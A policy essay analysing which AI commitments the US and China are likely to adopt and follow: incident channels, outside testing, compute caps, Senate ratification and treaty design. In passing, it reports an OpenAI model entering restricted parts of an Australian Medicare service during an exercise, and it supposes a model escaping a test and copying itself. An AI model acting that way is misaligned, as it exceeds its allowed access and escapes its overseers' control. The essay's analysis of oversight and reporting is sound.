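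Trump also argued against international rules at the Shenzhen meetings. He warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that competition between the two countries would not affect the military understanding. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

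The closest precedent is the September 2015 promise by President Obama and Xi that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen steeply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, soon after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and the promise came while Washington was threatening sanctions. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The promise probably helped for a time, though much of the decline was probably due to outside pressure. It was also easier to verify than the Shenzhen understanding, because companies can often detect and trace intrusions into their networks.

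### The White House Accord

The Trump administration's most detailed AI commitment of 2026 is with companies. On September 29, four days after Xi left the United States, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the signers called the accord "morally binding" and left room for Congress to legislate later. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that it creates no legally binding rules.

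The Accord is not an international agreement, and neither China nor any other government can complain if a company ignores it. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors are likely to apply.

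An earlier set of promises gives some idea of what to expect. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to Biden's White House in July 2023, and nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had disclosed publicly. The average was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average for protecting models from theft was 17 percent. The scores measure disclosure, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, so actual compliance could be better. Outside auditors could help, because they can examine evidence that a company won't publish.

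China relies more on legal duties. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public there have had to meet security requirements, and many must first pass a government assessment. The rules are stricter in form than the Accord, but they mainly concern content and social stability, so they may not cover the same dangers.

### The case for and against non-binding agreements

The AI declarations are part of a wider American shift toward non-binding international agreements. For *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway built two databases containing more than 3,000 American agreements in total. One holds joint statements and communiqués, and the other holds more formal documents, such as memorandums between government agencies. They found that non-binding agreements had become more common and now overshadow both treaties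 and binding executive agreements. Several of the most consequential recent American agreements were wholly or partly non-binding.

Nobody knows how many of these agreements exist. The State Department was not required to report them until September 2023, so the researchers had to assemble their own records. Older documents are probably harder to find, which could make the growth in agreements look somewhat steeper than it was.

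Speed is the main argument for avoiding Senate ratification. Trump and Xi announced an incident channel at the end of a three-day visit, whereas American ratification often takes years. Models defined in a 2026 treaty might be obsolete before the Senate voted on it. Avoiding the Senate also allows some agreements that would otherwise fail. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators signed an open letter opposing a nuclear deal with Iran, 13 more than needed to block a treaty. Obama concluded the deal that July as a political commitment.

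Nonbinding agreements can change what governments do. Under the Iran deal, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and admitted inspectors, who repeatedly found it was keeping to the main limits. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or any inspections. Both governments carried out large withdrawals, although American officials later accused Russia of not completing its share. The two leaders already wanted to move these weapons, partly because the Soviet Union was breaking up, so their promises may have mattered less than their shared fear of losing control of the weapons.

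The senators' letter also warned Iran that the next president could end the deal "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits about a year later. A treaty would have offered only partial protection, since Trump could have left it as he later left the missile treaty with Russia. But a Senate debate might have built more Republican support for keeping the deal.

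Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway are more concerned about scrutiny, which the 2023 reporting requirement only partly provides. The requirement exempts defense and intelligence, and it depends on the State Department having a text to send to Congress. The Shenzhen understanding may not have one. Senators can't easily judge whether a promise serves the country when they don't know which of three versions the president made.

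Chesterman's essay suggests, more hopefully, that today's AI declarations could harden into law, since human rights law grew in part from commitments that were deliberately broad in membership and modest in content. That precedent isn't very encouraging for the leading AI states. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was a non-binding UN resolution in 1948, the two covenants that turned it into treaties came 18 years later, and neither the United States nor China has ratified both.

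Secrecy makes reversal a bigger problem for military AI than it was for the Iran deal. Trump ended that deal in a televised speech, and inspectors reported when Iran went over its limits. Either government could abandon the Shenzhen understanding by changing the software in its weapons, and the other might not find out until a war.

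## Which AI commitments would bind the leading AI states

Trump and Xi can reach an understanding on AI in an afternoon, as they did in Shenzhen, but a promise made that way may leave both armies doing what they already planned. The treaty record offers a way to judge an AI commitment before anyone signs it, by asking five questions:

1. Does it ask for a change in conduct?
2. Is the rival bound too?
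3. Can others check compliance at a tolerable cost in secrecy?
4. Who must approve it at home?
5. Do the affected companies gain or lose?

### What the answers predict

A commitment that requires no change in conduct is easy to join and usually symbolic. The United States ratified the ICCPR with reservations to rules that would have changed its law, and the European Union ratified the AI convention after passing a stricter law of its own.

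If rival states accept the same limit, each has a reason to keep its promise after the leaders who made it have left office. Rights treaties lack this reciprocity, which is a fair objection to using them as a guide to AI agreements. The Senate's neglect of the women's convention is a poor guide to how senators would treat a limit that also restrained China. It is a much better guide to how they would treat a treaty on AI and human rights, because the United States would gain little from Chinese compliance.

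The Soviet record on missiles and biological weapons suggests that checking compliance matters most after a treaty takes effect. As with biological research, the same building can be used for both permitted and forbidden AI work. From outside, a data center used to train a new model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions.

Approval at home and the interests of companies mostly determine whether a state makes a commitment in the first place. Private companies make chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention covers, and Congress passed a law opening their plants to inspectors. Arms control has therefore reached private industry before, although some critics doubt its relevance to AI because private companies build AI, while governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. Private ownership does add a step, since a president who promised Xi a limit on training would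 need a statute, or a generous reading of an existing one, to make OpenAI obey it. Companies that stood to lose could lobby against the statute. China's regulators face fewer obstacles of this kind, though they have little authority over the armed forces.

### Seven commitments compared

The answers depend on what each commitment requires, and the table assumes a fairly demanding version of each. For example, the limit on autonomous weapons requires a human to approve each strike, and the ban on superintelligence includes controls on research.

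| Commitment | Change in conduct | Rival bound? | Checkable at a tolerable cost in secrecy? | Approval at home | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights principles for AI | US: modest. China: large, if it applied them to the state | Makes little difference | Partly in the US, through courts and the press; poorly in China | US: Senate, by custom. China: Party leaders | Little effect if rules for companies stay voluntary |
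| Incident notification | Small for both | Yes | Only when an incident comes to light, but at little cost | Executive alone in both | Some embarrassment |
| Human control of nuclear launch | None that either has planned | Yes | No | Executive alone in both, for a statement | Hardly affected |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Large for both | Yes, but Russia matters too | No | US: Senate or Congress. China: Party and military leaders | Arms makers lose |
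| Outside testing of frontier models | Moderate for both | Only if both use similar tests | Partly, by sharing results | US: Congress, for a legal duty. China: regulators | Mixed; large developers can bear it most easily |
| Cap on training compute, with inspection | Very large for both | Yes | Chips, yes; what they are doing, only with intrusive inspection | US: Senate or Congress. China: Party leaders, then the Standing Committee | Developers and chipmakers lose heavily |
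| Ban on superintelligence | Very large for both | Yes | Less than the cap, because research is easier to hide | Same as the cap | Developers lose a central goal |

The next table gives rough estimates based on these answers. The figures for law are the chance that the state will be legally bound by the end of 2030. The other figures apply if the state has accepted the commitment in its most likely form, such as an executive understanding on incidents or a treaty on compute. A commitment counts as followed in practice only if it changes what the state does.

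| Commitment | Binding in law: US | Binding in law: China | Enforceable at home: US | Enforceable at home: China | Followed in practice: US | Followed in practice: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights principles | Under 5% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Incident notification | 25% | 25% | 35% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Human control of nuclear launch | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Under 5% | Under 5% | 15% | 5% | 20% | 15% |
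| Outside testing | 10% | 10% | 60% | 75% | 55% | 45% |
| Compute cap | Under 5% | Under 5% | 90% | 85% | 65% | 55% |
| Ban on superintelligence | Under 5% | Under 5% | 85% | 80% | 45% | 40% |

The low figures for binding law are the most certain, because several independent obstacles make it unlikely. The figures for conduct could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points, since no rival powers have yet accepted an inspected limit on software and few past cases closely resemble AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and listed the usual objections, which are that AI has many civilian uses, is hard to detect, changes quickly and involves many private developers. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful where the cases differ, for example by showing why a policy that worked for warheads would fail for AI. That is a good reason to use past cases to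 find obstacles, but it doesn't make the percentages more precise.

The commitments that the leading AI states are least likely to adopt are among those most likely to change their conduct if adopted. The main exceptions are incident notification and outside testing, because they require substantive action without requiring either country to give up much.

### Why some easy promises would change little

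China could ratify a UN treaty on AI and human rights fairly quickly if it had no outside judges. Chinese courts would be very unlikely to enforce it against the Party. An American president would probably need the Senate's consent, and the Senate could declare the treaty non-self-executing, as it did with the ICCPR.

Both countries will probably keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, but a promise to do so will be only a small part of the reason. In December 2024, Congress declared it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, but it set no penalty for violating that policy.

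Requiring a human to approve each strike would change the United States' and China's plans more, but compliance would be hard to check because a software update could remove the approval step. Both countries would also have to worry about Russia.

Superintelligence usually means AI far better than humans at every cognitive task. A one-sentence ban on it would be easy to sign, because no company would admit that its current model was close to superintelligence. The ban would also need careful wording, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of all kinds. To work in time, it would have to limit the steps toward superintelligence, which would make it a compute cap with further restrictions.

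### Outside testing

Testing starts from a better position because some companies have already promised it. The American signers of the White House Accord agreed to hire outside auditors, and many Chinese chatbots must pass a government assessment before release. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the two governments also plan to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models. A law requiring every large developer to have its models tested would stop less careful companies from undercutting those that already pay for testing.

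Tests of AI models are a weaker foundation for an agreement than chemical analysis. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's score, and that Britain's AI institute says its evaluations can't certify a model as safe. It also notes that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. The United States and China could therefore both test honestly and still disagree about whether a model should be released.

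For that reason, domestic testing laws are much more likely than a binding treaty. They would also stay in force if the two governments quarreled, although each country could choose tests that its own companies pass.

### Incident notification and the earlier hotlines

Under the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September, each government is supposed to admit a serious AI failure quickly, possibly before it understands the cause. This is a small but uncomfortable change in conduct, even though the rival has promised the same.

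During the Cold War, a 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. A 1972 agreement set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other at sea, and the two navies met about once a year to review complaints, even in the tense early 1980s. Both were executive agreements, and an AI agreement of the same kind could legally bind the United States without a Senate vote.

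The AI channel has no comparable details yet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The 1971 agreement shows that rivals can write down such criteria.

Staffing is the larger worry with China. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's Asia policy coordinator, complained in 2021 that American calls on an existing hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. Chinese officials often withhold communication when they are angry with Washington. The Soviet navy behaved differently, possibly because its captains often risked collision and needed the rules themselves.

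The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and Swedish monitors detected the radiation before the Soviet announcement. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect others. The Soviet Union ratified it that December, China in 1987 and the United States in 1988. All three will evidently accept a legal duty to warn others when the duty is narrow and lets them keep running their reactors.

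But the convention relies on countries to report their own accidents. In 2017 monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals, and Russia never acknowledged an accident. An AI incident may leave even less evidence abroad. Chinese engineers would probably notice if an American model attacked a Chinese power company, but if the model escaped a test and copied itself onto other American computers, China might never learn that the United States had failed to warn it.

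A government also can't pass on what a company hasn't told it. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. Information Age reported in November 2026 that Australia's government did not learn of this until September. An incident channel between governments therefore needs domestic rules that require companies to report incidents. California passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, which is far too slow for a crisis. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical networks as little as an hour to report a serious cyber incident.

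Companies risk little from such rules beyond embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. The channel is easy to approve, requires little disclosure of secrets and benefits both sides, so it will probably produce at least some warnings that would not otherwise have been sent. Those warnings are most likely to concern incidents the other side would have noticed anyway.

### Published drafts of a compute cap

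Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute generally produces a more capable model. Compute is easier to regulate than software because it depends on expensive chips from a few suppliers. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed international agreements would start regulating at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range.

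The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, has published one of the most detailed draft agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* of the draft notes that about 30 models had already used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, so leading developers would have to stop training new models at anything like their current scale.

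The draft has the United States and China lead the agreement through an executive council that decides unanimously. Verification would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Governments find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers.
2. They move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.
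3. Inspectors watch the factories that make new chips and track each sale.
4. At the monitored facilities, inspectors check whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one.

Counting chips exposes fairly little, much as New START inspectors could count covered warheads without seeing how they worked. Checking what the chips are doing exposes far more. Under the draft, a company would have to report its code and data and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors to train a model between the two thresholds. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leaks and hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually reduce the need for people on site. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security, which would be worse where armed forces or intelligence agencies also used the same chips.

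The draft also lets the United States or China veto a surprise "challenge" inspection of its own territory, because these inspections need approval from the council, which acts only by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, stopping one takes a three-quarters vote. The veto would make the draft easier to accept but would leave each country relying heavily on its own spies to find hidden chips.

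### Who would lose from a cap

Both governments could reasonably see the cap as a defeat. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead in AI, which Finke, citing an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, puts at about seven months. China would have to stop catching up while American companies kept the better models they had already trained. According to Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Beijing might object to the cap for the same reason.

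Chips would be hard to separate from the wider trade dispute. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the November meeting. China would probably ask the United States to relax those controls in exchange for inspections, but the draft would supervise chip sales even more closely.

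Under a cap, developers could not build larger models, and chipmakers would lose many of their sales. Established developers might recover a little, because they could keep selling models trained before the cap while newcomers could not train competing ones. But their investors expect growth, so the industry seems unlikely to campaign for a cap as chemical companies did for their treaty.

### Keeping a cap up to date and getting out of it

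AI changes faster than treaties are ratified. A fixed threshold would soon be out of date because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same compute. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. MIRI's draft would let a technical body change them, subject to a veto by either government, and would let the body's director make emergency changes for up to 30 days.

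There is some precedent for tightening a treaty's limits without a new round of ratifications. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members do this for chemicals it already covers. The U.S. Senate approved the protocol 83 to 0. But in 2006 a U.S. federal appeals court refused to treat certain later decisions by its members as enforceable American law. Congress could avoid this problem for AI by authorizing a regulator to adopt new thresholds.

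The draft's limits on research would be harder to defend. They would cover research into more efficient training methods, which might otherwise let a developer stay under the compute cap while building a more capable model than the cap is meant to allow. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. An American court might also strike down a ban on publishing such research as a restriction on speech. The United States entered a reservation to part of the ICCPR on the same ground.

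The proposed exit terms vary widely:

| | MIRI's draft | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months, after extraordinary events |
| During the notice period | Other members may act to ensure that the state can't pursue superintelligence once it leaves | No requirement to give up that ability |
| Relaxing the limits | A review every three years; basic changes need consensus | A new body sets conditions after a fixed period |

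Finke arrived at a four-month notice period by imagining that a country outside the agreement had acquired enough chips to match its members and was starting to build a data center. The fastest such project had taken about four months, so members would have time to respond. Four months is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements, but it would make joining less risky for a government that might change its mind about AI.

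MIRI's terms offer more protection on paper, but they require a departing government to help remove the equipment it is leaving the agreement to use. None of the major arms treaties that the United States has left required that, and a president who wanted to leave would have little reason to cooperate. The clause would be more effective if other members could switch off the chips remotely, as some researchers have proposed.

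### Sixty-seven votes in the new Senate

The Democratic caucus will hold 56 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027 (Altimari and Lesniewski 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*), including two senators who caucus with the party but don't belong to it (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). If all 100 senators voted and the whole caucus supported a treaty, it would also need the votes of 11 of the 44 Republicans, or a quarter of them.

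Past votes show how demanding that is. The table applies the share of Republicans who supported four earlier treaties to the new Senate:

| Treaty | Republican votes in favor | Equivalent among 44 Republicans | Total with 56 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | 29 of 55 | 23 | 79 |
| New START, 2010 | 13 of 39 | 15 | 71 |
| Disability convention, 2012 | 8 of 46 | 8 | 64 |
| Test ban, 1999 | 4 of 54 | 3 | 59 |

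A compute cap would pass with four votes to spare if it had as much Republican support as New START, but would fall three votes short if it had only as much as the disability convention. All four treaty votes took place under Democratic presidents. Trump might win over more Republicans, as the research on hawkish presidents suggests, but he might also lose some Democrats who distrust his terms with China or whose states depend on the AI industry.

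The main obstacle for now is the president rather than the Senate. Trump opposes global rules on AI and has submitted no such treaty. The new Senate will sit until January 3, 2029, 17 days before Trump's term ends, so if he serves out his term, no other president can send this Senate a treaty. Its Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings, but the Senate has no AI treaty to consider. In China, the Standing Committee would almost certainly approve a cap if Xi wanted one.

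A crisis could change these calculations. MIRI expects that an alarming near miss might prompt rapid action, and Hatz's review describes a brief period around 1945 when leading figures seriously considered giving up national control of nuclear technology. The atomic bomb did not lead to international control, but within five months of the Chernobyl accident, states had agreed on a duty to notify each other of nuclear accidents. If an AI disaster occurs, governments will probably agree first to share warnings or test models. If they blamed each other for the disaster, they could also become less willing to slow AI development.

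### Proposals for avoiding the obstacles

Congress could avoid the two-thirds vote by passing a statute that authorizes the president to join a compute cap as a congressional-executive agreement. Ordinary Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate, so supporters in the new Senate would need four Republican votes instead of 11. The same statute could make the cap enforceable against American companies, even after a president left the agreement.

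The statutory route still requires a willing president. Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto, and even then it could not make Trump conclude an agreement with China. Senators might also insist on their traditional role in arms control, although the 1972 interim agreement on strategic weapons is a precedent for the statutory route.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. This would lower the immediate burden on companies, which could continue as long as they passed. It might also attract senators who doubt the danger but would accept a pause if the danger became clear. The treaty would still have to settle who decides on a pause. The United States and China have repeatedly refused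 to let outside judges rule on their conduct, and they would also resist giving a foreign institute power over OpenAI or DeepSeek. Both governments would more readily accept a treaty that left the decision to each country's own institute, but they would have less reason to trust it.

A treaty can also be written to take effect only if the rival ratifies it, so that neither country is bound alone. The test ban treaty has a similar rule, which requires 44 countries to ratify, and it is still not in force after 30 years. But a cap that required only the United States and China to ratify would have far fewer possible holdouts.

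*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments deploy AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. An army's agent might refuse an officer's order to attack a power grid that the treaty protected. The article argues that this could reduce intrusive monitoring and stop agents from exploiting loopholes. The approach could be most useful for limits on military and cyber operations.

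Each government would still need to know that the other was running only treaty-following agents. The proposal therefore replaces some inspection of conduct with inspection of software, which may be easier if the two sides can find a way to verify an agent without revealing how it works. It also mainly covers agents that governments deploy, so it would do little to stop a private company from training a larger model.

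MIRI suggests reaching its cap in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then open communication channels, notify each other of major training runs and test verification methods together before agreeing on limits. These steps would reduce uncertainty about inspections and let each side learn whether the other keeps smaller promises. The September incident channel could be an early part of that process, but success at one stage may not lead quickly to the next. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and a partial test ban that August, but a comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996.
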